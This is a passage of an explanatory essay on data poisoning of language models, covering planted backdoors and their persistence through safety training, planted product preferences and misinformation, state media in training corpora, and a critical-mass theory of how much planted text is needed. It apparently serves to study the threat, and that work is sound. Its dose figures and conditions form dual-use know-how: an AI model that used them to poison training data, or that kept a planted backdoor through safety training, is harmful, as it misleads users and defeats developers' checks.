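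Correcting the behaviour directly takes far less data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply weakened the language switch, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%, though not zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero, with or without general instruction tuning first. But the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove, so they could choose corrective examples more precisely than a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted.

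### Does size make a backdoor last longer?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two planted behaviours. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Training on example answers was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller models.

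Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviours after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. Hubinger's experiment shows that a model can keep a firmly established backdoor through safety training, but it did not test whether a small amount of text in a pretraining corpus could establish one that firmly.

Later studies disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found more success in larger models, while Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only when the planted behaviour was repeating the prompt. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that, for one method of planting a backdoor by fine-tuning, persistence reached 91% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Graf and colleagues likewise found that larger models kept proportionally less of a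 planted preference after instruction tuning.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Graf and colleagues compare the effect before and after instruction tuning, which shows how much of it a model retains. Hu and colleagues mainly measure success at the end of training, because their pretrained models could not yet act as agents. They suggest that their larger models retained more of what they had learned, but those models may instead have learned the association better in the first place.

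### Larger models and midtraining

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models (the most capable available) to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. They may be right, but their main experiment held the planted share at 0.1%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that share is 15 billion tokens, or about 75 million documents of the length they used. Their original 500,000 documents would be only about 0.0007% of the corpus. It is unknown whether a larger model's greater capacity to learn would offset that dilution for a behaviour this difficult.

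Existing experiments do not show that 250 documents could plant a lasting, complicated behaviour in a frontier model. In one experiment, 250 documents taught models to output gibberish, and in another, Claude kept more complicated backdoors through safety training. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against assuming that success rates carry over from one experiment to another.

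Midtraining adds another uncertainty, and Hu and colleagues did not include it. If the planted text is in the pretraining corpus, the model then trains on a long stretch of selected data before post-training begins. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, but Souly and colleagues tracked the fading of the language switch over only 3,000 batches, or about 6 billion tokens.

Text planted in the midtraining data would make up a larger share and come later, so it might have a stronger effect. But coming later doesn't always help. When Souly and colleagues placed the planted examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning and lowered the learning rate steadily towards zero, the attack failed because the last updates were too small.

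## How much text does it take to shift what a model tells everyone?

A backdoor affects only people whose requests contain the trigger. Someone who wants a model to favour one company, or to repeat a false claim about vaccines, needs a change that shows up whenever anyone asks about the subject. This is harder because the corpus already contains other people's writing about the subject, such as ordinary web pages that discuss Boeing and Airbus. It contains almost no ordinary text about a made-up trigger, so the planted documents are the model's only evidence of what should follow the trigger.

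Suppose, as a crude approximation, that a model favoured each of two rivals in proportion to the number of statements on its side. If each side had 1,000 statements, planting 500 more for one rival would raise its share from 50% to 60%. If each had 100,000, the same 500 would raise it to only 50.1%. If neither had any, as with a made-up trigger, a single statement would give its side a 100% share. Models don't count statements like this, but the example suggests that a signal's share of the text on its topic should matter more for beliefs than for backdoors.

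### Praise for one of two rivals

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoned training data could plant beliefs in a model, using a single dose of 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. They used 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. The poisoned text favoured a randomly chosen product in each product pair and the false answer in each factual comparison. Each pair had 40 questions for training and 10 for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models assigned the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative on more pairs than clean models did, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is bigger than California, the largest model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

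The 0.001% result was for making a model produce gibberish, and the experiment on beliefs used much more text. If that text was divided evenly among the 100 pairs, each pair got about a million tokens.

Graf and colleagues tested smaller doses in 2026. They took three of the same pairs (Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna, Citroen and Renault) and wrote 60 short questions and answers for each, all favouring the same company in the pair. They planted 40 of these in the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They trained a separate model for each pair and dose at five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Then they instruction-tuned every model on clean chat and safety examples.

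Clean models assign a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted company in 51% to 57% of test comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this score, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
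| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the effect in the largest model has nearly levelled off by the middle dose, which produces 98% of the shift that the largest dose does. The smallest dose produces 59%. At the largest dose the score is about 71%, so the model still prefers the other company in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

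Repetition may explain some of this. At about 50 tokens per example, the smallest dose in the largest model amounts to roughly 10,000 examples. There were only 40 different texts, so each appeared about 260 times at that dose and about 26,000 times at the largest. The model may have had nothing more to learn from those 40 texts, in which case the plateau is not a general limit on how far a preference can move.

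Because the corpus grew with the model, the same percentage meant 20 times as much planted text for the largest model as for the smallest. This makes it possible to compare models that trained on similar amounts of planted text at very different shares:

| Planted text | Model and share | Shift before tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 tokens | 65M, 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 tokens | 709M, 0.001% | +11.1 |
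| 2.6 million tokens | 65M, 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million tokens | 709M, 0.01% | +17.6 |

The shifts are similar, even though the 709-million-parameter model's corpus was 11 times larger and presumably had about 11 times as much ordinary text about these companies. By the crude calculation above, that extra text should have weakened the effect. Perhaps the larger model learned enough more from each planted example to offset the dilution. Or perhaps ordinary text about Boeing seldom says whether Boeing is better than Airbus, so adding more of it does little to weaken the effect. Graf and colleagues did not separately vary the amount of ordinary text about the companies, so we can't tell from their results whether either explanation is right.

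Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. In the largest model, the shift at the highest dose fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, about 14% of its original size. Dose made little difference after tuning, with shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points across a hundredfold range. The test has only 20 comparisons per pair of companies, or 60 in all, so a single comparison changes the result by about 1.7 points and the order of those three shifts isn't meaningful. Graf and colleagues also tried two other layouts of the planted text at the highest dose. In the largest model, the shifts after tuning were +2.2 and −0.3 points, so the true remaining effect may be close to zero.

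### What users would actually read

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how well a score comparing two prepared answers predicts the decisions that result from a model's answers. They further trained eight existing models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each false capital. When asked directly, the models rated the false capital as more likely in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

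The same models then played a guessing game. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained the same way on true statements, even though the false belief was almost universal in the direct test.

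The direct test can also miss an effect. At a dose of 500 statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which it switched from the true capital to the false one. In those cases the true answer's lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, so it was barely ahead. Graf and colleagues' score is also all-or-nothing, so it would not show whether their models preferred the right company by a much smaller margin after instruction tuning.

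Tian and Rizoiu also tested written answers, using real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on 100 misleading passages, about 4,500 tokens or 1.76% of a short run of 256,000 tokens.

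They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. In 15 of 36 answers, the models asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The count ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but every run had a higher rate than either control.

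Graf and colleagues' smallest dose for their largest model was over 100 times as much text as the bushfire passages. But the bushfire passages had the advantage of coming after pretraining and making up a much larger share of what the model was then learning from. The bushfire result shows how little text can change an answer in those conditions, but it can't be used to calculate how much text would be needed in a pretraining corpus.

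### Existing propaganda

Governments have already filled parts of the web with one-sided text, most of it written for human readers. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public multilingual collection of training text (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, 2026). By comparing five-word sequences, they matched 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents to such media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24%, about 15 times the overall rate.

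Waight and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, a 2023 model from Meta, on this kind of text. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Like the bushfire posts, this text came at the end of training, when a modest number of documents has more effect than it would earlier.

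Commercial models show a pattern consistent with the training experiment. When human raters compared the models' Chinese and English answers to the same political questions, they found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. This evidence is indirect, because Chinese and English training data differ in many ways besides the amount of state media. Together, though, the two findings make an influence from state media plausible.

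The effect could be larger in languages with less text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a large public web corpus came from state media, a category that in this paper includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media made up 0.19% of English pages collected in 2025, 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. More than half of the Belarusian and Uyghur state media pages came from outlets whose editorial line the state controls.

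### One token in 100,000

The smallest share of training data that researchers have linked to harmful medical answers is 0.001%, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025). Alber and colleagues trained models on versions of The Pile with AI-written medical misinformation added. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

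The 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. According to TechSpot, the study's 60 medical topics appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. If those topics made up the same share of the tokens, and vaccines accounted for one-sixtieth of that, the model would have trained on about 75 million tokens of ordinary text about vaccines, and the planted articles would be about 1.3% of the text on the subject. This is a rough estimate. The true share is lower if vaccines are discussed more than the average topic, and higher if many of the documents mention them only in passing.

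The 4.8% increase is also hard to interpret because *Poison the AI Well* does not make clear whether Alber and colleagues meant a relative increase or percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 10% of prompts, the first would bring that to about 10.5% and the second to 14.8%. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the prompts were adversarial, so we can't infer from the rate how often an ordinary patient would get a harmful answer. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose, but we would need a clean model's error rate to attribute those errors to the planted text.

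The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. Instruction tuning did not undo the damage, although it removed most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' largest models. The damage may have persisted because general instruction data contains little about vaccines and so does little to change what the model learned about them. The two teams also used different models, tuning data and measures, any of which could explain the difference in results.

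Alber and colleagues estimate that the same attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, up from 2,000, because the corpus is 20 times as large. This estimate assumes that planted text must make up the same share of the corpus whatever its size. The gibberish experiments contradict that assumption for backdoors, and no experiment has established it for medical beliefs.

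### Why did larger models lose more of the preference?

After instruction tuning, the smallest model in Graf and colleagues' experiment kept 40% of the shift from the highest dose, and the largest kept 14%. By contrast, the agent command that Hu and colleagues planted appeared more often in larger models. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrasting results.

The first is the trigger. Clean chat examples include explanations, recommendations and comparisons, which could weaken a one-sided view of two companies. They don't include the trigger, so they don't directly train the model to stop responding to it. If larger models also learn more from each tuning example, they would lose more of a preference while keeping a backdoor. This would explain both trends, but neither team tested it.

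Hu and colleagues' test also demands more ability than the brand test. To succeed, an agent has to write a complete command, which a more capable model is better able to do, whereas a model can score highly on the brand test without being able to write a sensible sentence. At the highest dose, models of every size had already reached about the same brand score before tuning, so the score could not show whether the preference was more firmly established in the larger ones.

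The amount of training also differed. Hu and colleagues used a fixed corpus, which came to 167 tokens per parameter for their smallest model and 25 for their largest. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40, so their largest model was trained on far more planted text than their smallest. A shortage of planted text therefore can't explain why the largest model kept less of the effect. It was also trained on far more clean text, which might have made the preference easier to reverse.

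The trend is less regular than a comparison of the smallest and largest models suggests. At the lowest dose, the shift that remained after tuning was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest, but it peaked at 4.2 in a model of intermediate size. The larger models lost a bigger proportion of their shift at that dose mainly because they had shifted further before tuning. All of these models are tiny by current standards. In Waight and colleagues' audits of commercial models, the gap between Chinese and English answers grew with model size, so it would be unwise to assume that tuning removes planted opinions more easily from larger models.

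### False answers that need no training

A chatbot can repeat a false claim that was never in its training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the software adds the pages it finds to the user's question without changing the model's weights. The effect depends on which few pages the search returns, not on the size of the training corpus. When Li and colleagues supplied models with a country's state media articles about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims without any training. The shift was largest for articles in English.

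Public debate about the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, has often mixed up the two routes. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports an American Sunlight Project count of more than 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, said the network was trying to influence chatbots, and that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions.

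Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to four popular chatbots, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), only four of which used the site to support a false claim. The researchers attribute NewsGuard's higher figure partly to obscure questions and partly to its counting answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

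Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about claims that mainstream news outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. They argue that if the network had influenced the models' training, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

That is good evidence that Pravda citations were rare and that search can explain many of them, but it is weaker evidence about training. Planted text in a corpus should also have the most effect on obscure subjects, where it makes up a larger share of what the model learns, so both explanations predict false answers to narrow questions. Search results from the Pravda network also can't account for most of the errors, since at least 17 of the 21 false answers did not cite a Pravda site in support. Those answers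 could have come from other web pages, training or the model's guesswork, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms.

Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help separate the two routes, because the model could then draw only on its training. The two routes also need different remedies. A search engine can stop returning a bad page the same day, but a claim learned in training stays in the weights until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

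## Why do some effects depend on a number of documents and others on a share?

About 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish response in models trained on corpora of very different sizes, but the effect of one-sided text about a company or a vaccine probably depends on what else the corpus contains on that subject. A theory about coordinated groups of people helps explain the difference. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked what share of a platform's users must change their data in the same way to control what the platform's model learns. They were thinking of freelancers and video makers who want an algorithm to treat them better, but the same mathematics applies to an attacker.

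### Outvoting the ordinary data

The main results concern classifiers, which are models that choose a label from a fixed list. Each person supplies one training example, consisting of features x (such as the text of a résumé) and a label y (such as "web developer"). A fraction α of the people form a collective. Every member adds an agreed signal to their features, which turns x into g(x), and changes the label to a target y\*. The classifier then learns from the mixture

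P = αP\* + (1 − α)P₀

where P\* is the distribution of altered examples and P₀ the distribution of ordinary ones. The collective's success, S(α), is the probability that the classifier gives the target label to a new example with the signal added.

Success depends on how often ordinary examples already carry the signal, written ξ, and on how strongly those examples contradict the target, written Δ. To find Δ, take the probability of the most common label minus the probability of the target label for each form of the signal, and use the largest result. Δ is 0 if the target is already the most common label for every form, and 1 if all ordinary examples of some form have the same label, and it isn't the target.

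Suppose the classifier is optimal, meaning that it knows the mixture exactly and always chooses the most common label. For an input x that carries the signal, the target label has a total weight of

αP\*(x) + (1 − α)P₀(x)P₀(y\*|x)

and any other label y has only

(1 − α)P₀(x)P₀(y|x)

because no altered example carries it. The target therefore wins if

αP\*(x) > (1 − α)P₀(x)Δₓ

where Δₓ is the contradiction at x. Dividing the right side by the left gives the ratio

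r(x) = ((1 − α)/α) × Δₓ × P₀(x)/P\*(x)

and the target wins whenever r(x) is below 1.

Now score each input 1 if the target wins and 0 if it loses. The score is never lower than 1 − r(x), which is at most 1 when the target wins and at most 0 when it loses. New examples with the signal added are distributed like the altered training examples, so the average score over P\* is the success rate, and it is at least the average of 1 − r(x). In that average, each r(x) is multiplied by P\*(x), which cancels the P\*(x) in its denominator. What remains is the sum of P₀(x)Δₓ over all inputs with the signal, and this is at most Δξ. So

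S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' theorem for an optimal classifier. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later survey, gives a simpler version without Δ, which amounts to assuming the worst case of Δ = 1.

### Imperfect learners

Real classifiers do not know the exact mixture. Hardt and colleagues represent this with a number ε: the classifier chooses the most common label according to probabilities that may differ from the true ones by up to ε. In the version of their paper from August 2024, Δ in the bound becomes

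((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)

They revised this factor after another researcher, Etienne Gauthier, pointed out a mistake, but it is still slightly too small. Its proof relies on the claim that the target label wins if its lead over every other label exceeds ε/(1 − ε), which is 11.1 percentage points when ε is 0.1. But suppose 56% of the examples with the signal carry the target label and 44% carry another. A classifier whose probabilities are off by 0.1 may estimate these shares as 46% and 54% and choose the wrong label, even though the target's true lead is 12 points.

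A safe lead has to exceed 2ε, since the target can lose ε while its rival gains ε. Repeating the derivation with that condition gives

(Δ + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)

which is the factor that Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, use. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is 1.5 instead of 1.25. The correction makes little practical difference for a good classifier. As ε approaches 0.5, both factors grow without limit and the bound guarantees nothing.

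### The critical mass

Rearranging the bound for an optimal classifier shows that the collective has critical mass for a chosen level of success S once its share reaches

α = Δξ / (Δξ + 1 − S)

The table shows the result for a 90% success rate when ordinary examples completely contradict the target (Δ = 1). The last column uses the larger of the two factors for an imperfect classifier.

| Ordinary examples that carry the signal (ξ) | Sufficient share, optimal classifier | Sufficient share, ε = 0.1 |
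|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.0015% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 33% | 43% |

A tiny group can succeed with a rare signal, but a common one may require a third of the population. These figures are upper limits on the critical mass because the bound must cover the least favourable arrangement of the ordinary data. If all examples with the signal looked identical to the classifier, the target label would need only a simple majority among them, which a collective of about 4.8% would have at ξ = 5%. The 33% figure covers the case where the signal takes many forms and the ordinary examples are concentrated on just enough of them to win 10% of the time.

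The collective needs one example for every ordinary example that carries the signal in the easy case, and ten in the hard case. The rest of the dataset has no direct effect, so the theory is about topic share, with the signal as the topic.

A language model usually samples its answers instead of always choosing the most likely one. If it reproduced the frequencies in its training data perfectly, it would give the planted answer as often as that answer appears in matching text. For the model to give the planted answer 90% of the time, an attacker would need nine planted examples for every contradicting one, which is close to the ten in the bound.

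Collectives often cannot change labels. A freelancer can edit a résumé, but the platform may decide which skills to record. Hardt and colleagues therefore also analyse a strategy in which members add the signal only if their example already has the target label. If the target has a probability of at least p for every input, the bound for an optimal classifier becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ

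With p = 10% and ξ = 0.1%, the share sufficient for 90% success rises from 1% to 9%.

Making a classifier ignore something is harder still. A collective might want a video's length, or a sensitive personal detail, to have no effect on the prediction. Let τ measure how much that detail changes the label probabilities, averaged over the population. The sufficient share for an optimal classifier is then

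α = 2τ / (2τ + 1 − S)

If τ is 5% and the target is again 90%, this comes to 50%. The collective can't choose a rare signal here, because the association it wants to remove appears throughout everyone's data.

### Tests on résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using 25,000 for training. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. After every 20 words, the collective inserted a small dash that no other résumé contained. In more than 2,000 training runs, the researchers varied the size of the collective and measured how often the model chose the target skill for test résumés with the dash added.

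When members could also change the label, they consistently controlled the model's output by altering well under 0.5% of the dataset, fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, the model began to include the target skill among its tags once about 10% of the résumés with that skill carried the dash. Those résumés made up about 1% of the dataset for the rarest of the three skills tested and 5% for the most common. Even then, the target skill did not reliably become the model's first choice.

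Two further experiments support the theory's account of why collectives fail. Randomising some of the labels weakened the other patterns in the data and made the text-only strategy much more successful at controlling the first choice. Training for more passes through the data also helped the collective, which fits the prediction that a better learner is easier to steer. Changing the spacing of the dashes made little difference.

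The theory assumes that everyone follows the instructions. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses the same résumé data to test what happens when some members insert the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places. In some cases, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. A collective with 0.25% of the data, where 10% of members made mistakes, did better than one with 0.5%, where 40% made mistakes. The larger collective had more members who followed the instructions (0.30% of the data, compared with 0.225%), so the mistakes themselves must have done some harm.

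Mistakes can do such harm when they pair the correct signal with the wrong label, because they then count as evidence against the collective. Karan and colleagues add a term for this to the bound, and the same term can describe a rival group. Battiloro and colleagues extend the bound to any number of groups. Suppose two groups of equal size want different labels, and a fifth of the second group's altered examples happen to carry the first group's signal. The first group's guaranteed success then falls by 20 percentage points, whereas it wouldn't fall if both groups wanted the same label. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calculates bounds for two partly conflicting groups in populations of various sizes.

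*Crowding Out The Noise* studies training with differential privacy, which guarantees that a model would turn out nearly the same if one person's record were different. To provide this guarantee, the developer caps how far any single example can push the weights and adds random noise to every update. The paper reports that this lowered the success of collectives on several datasets. The cap suggests why the number of examples matters. If a batch contains k of the collective's examples, their combined push is at most k times the cap, however strong the signal in each one, so members can overcome more noise only by adding more examples.

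The absolute size of a group also matters for planning. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, note that Hardt and colleagues' bounds contain quantities that members would not know, such as how often outsiders' data carries the signal. Members can pool their own data to estimate these quantities, and the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the group's size. A group that makes up 1% of a large platform's users can therefore plan better than one that makes up 1% of a small platform's, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable to a group of the same relative size. Gauthier and colleagues also show that success can rise in steps, as the collective succeeds with one form of the signal after another. If the steps are close together, the result looks like a smooth dose-response curve.

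A small critical mass doesn't guarantee that anyone will join. Hardt and colleagues suppose that each member bears a cost c and that outsiders receive a fraction γ of the benefit without taking part. Joining is then worthwhile only if the collective's success rate, S(α), exceeds c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the collective must already succeed more than 40% of the time before a self-interested person would join. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 200%, which is impossible to reach, so no self-interested person would join. The benefit also depends on how the platform uses its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that if a favourable prediction adds β to a member's revenue, the average gain is about S(α) × β.

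### Signals that nobody else uses

If no ordinary example carries the signal, ξ is zero and the bound guarantees complete success for a collective of any size, so a single altered résumé among a billion would be enough. This is because the bound assumes that the classifier has access to the exact mixture and never has to learn from a limited number of examples.

The dash in the résumé experiment had no conflicting examples to overcome, but one résumé was still not enough. The collective needed dozens, and fewer when the model made more passes through the data. Each example changes the weights only slightly, so when nothing conflicts with a signal, the main constraint is how many times the model trains on it. There is no obvious reason for the number required to grow with the amount of unrelated text.

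*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), which Hardt and colleagues cite, shows theoretically that a fixed number of altered examples is enough to plant a backdoor in a two-label classifier if the classifier has enough spare capacity to memorise them. This supports the explanation for the near-constant number of documents in the gibberish experiment, but the capacity condition is important.

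### Facts that stay unlearned

Repetition alone does not always teach a model a fact, even when no other text contradicts that fact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They wrote these facts into short biographies, varying the wording each time, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained models on the mixture and checked whether the models could complete sentences about each person exactly.

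A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the data, the model memorised almost none of them. Accuracy started to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given biographies of 1.28 million people, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the data but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. The same kind of jump appeared in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and in a task of calculating the slope of a line. It also appeared in the models' prediction error, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it.

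Longer training barely helped below the critical share. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero.

In further runs, they varied the share from 20% to 80% and measured how long the 70-million-parameter model took to reach a given accuracy. Above a share of about 40%, training time was roughly inversely proportional to the share, so the model needed about the same number of exposures to each biography. At lower shares, training time rose much faster as the share fell. At 25%, it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the results at 30% and above would predict. The number of exposures therefore describes the requirement well at higher shares, but at lower shares the requirement also depends on the share itself.

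Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. They compare training to packing a bag that is too small for everything, where the best strategy is to choose the items with the most value for the space they take up. A model reduces its average error most by storing whatever improves its predictions most per unit of capacity. In simplified form, biographies are worth storing if

r × b > (1 − r) × w(M)

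where b is the improvement on biographies from one more unit of capacity and w(M) is the improvement on web text from using that unit there instead, in a model of size M. If the left side is smaller, the model does better by storing more patterns from the web text. Repeating the whole mixture for longer changes neither side.

The account also predicts that biographies become worth storing at a lower share in larger models. A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in the web text, so it gains less from using additional capacity on that text. Gu and colleagues derive a power law relating the critical share to model size and confirm it for both the invented biographies and real facts from Wikipedia.

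The value of storing one person's details also depends on how often that person appears. If biographies of N people make up a share r of the data, each person accounts for r/N of it. Gu and colleagues found that randomly discarding some biographies, while keeping r the same, could make a model memorise more people. Adding shorter versions of the same facts also helped, since each fact then appeared more often in the same amount of text.

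This makes the contrast with the gibberish experiment less stark. When biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the tokens, each biography supplied about 0.00006%. The 250 gibberish documents supplied between 0.00016% and 0.0035%, so the planted response was about 3 to 56 times as common as any one biography. The amounts of text were similar, since 3,000 exposures came to roughly 320,000 tokens per person and the planted documents came to 420,000 tokens.

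The gibberish response also needs far less capacity, because it is one rule repeated in every planted document, whereas the biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts. The models in the gibberish experiment were also larger, with at least 600 million parameters. If the same account applies to backdoors, a model would store a simple trigger at a share much too low for it to store a large collection of facts.

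### A possible combined explanation

These results suggest that a signal may have to meet three requirements to change a model's behaviour. The model must train on enough examples to learn the signal. The signal must be common enough to justify the space it takes up in the model. It must also outweigh any text that points to a different answer. Under this hypothesis, the amount of data needed would depend on whichever requirement is hardest to meet.

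If capacity is not a problem, the number of documents needed in a corpus of D documents would be roughly the larger of n₀ and

D × Δξ / (Δξ + 1 − S)

where n₀ is the number needed to learn the signal when nothing contradicts it. The table applies this to a corpus of one billion documents, with n₀ = 250, S = 90% and Δ = 1. The value of n₀ comes from the gibberish experiment and would be different for other behaviours.

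| Ordinary documents that contradict the signal | Needed to outweigh them | Needed overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 9.9 million | 9.9 million |

The requirement changes from a count to a share at about 25 contradicting documents. Doubling the corpus with unrelated text leaves every row almost unchanged. Doubling it with more text of the same kind doubles the number of contradicting documents, which also doubles the requirement in the last two rows. The same effect could look like a fixed number in one experiment and a fixed percentage in another, depending on what the researchers added to enlarge the corpus.

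Backdoor experiments fit this reasonably well. Their triggers rarely occur in ordinary text, and Souly et al. and Pallakonda et al. both found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share. The corrective examples in Souly et al. fit too, because they directly contradicted the planted response and a small number weakened it.

The evidence on opinions is less clear. Graf and colleagues found that shifts in brand preference followed the amount of planted text more closely than its share, which suggests that they depend on a count. The hypothesis can explain this if ordinary text rarely compares the two companies, which would make ξ small, but nobody measured how often it does. Until someone measures this, the hypothesis has little value because it could explain either result.

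Hardt and colleagues' text-only experiment fits the hypothesis less well. The dash was absent from all other résumés, so the number needed should have been similar for every skill. Instead, it was about 10% of the résumés with the target skill, or roughly 275 for the rarest skill and 1,250 for the most common. One possible reason is that these résumés already had the target label, so the model could predict it from their ordinary words, and learning about the dash would have improved its predictions little. The hypothesis does not account for this competition between the dash and the ordinary words.

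The formula also has no term for clean data that helps the signal, as the ordinary number lists did in Clarke and colleagues' experiment.

The hypothesis also does not predict n₀ for a new behaviour. A larger n₀ for harder behaviours would fit the failures at low doses in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but it would not explain why one of their smaller models did much better than a larger one with the same number of planted documents.

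Researchers could test the capacity requirement by growing the corpus while keeping the model the same size. A fixed number of planted documents would then become an ever smaller share, and at some point the planted response should no longer be worth storing. The gibberish experiment varied the corpus only fourfold at a fixed model size, which may be too little to reach that point. To test the requirement to outweigh other text, researchers would need to vary the amounts of contradicting and unrelated text separately. Image generators offer a rough version of this comparison, because planted pictures compete with few ordinary ones when the concept is rare and with many when it is common.

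## Can an outsider get that much text into a real corpus?

Researchers who study poisoning usually put the planted documents straight into the training data. An outsider has to publish text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. A text's inclusion probability is the chance that it makes it from a web page into the final corpus. In one case, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish response, and the lower the inclusion probability, the more an outsider must publish to get that many into a corpus.

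### From a comment to a corpus

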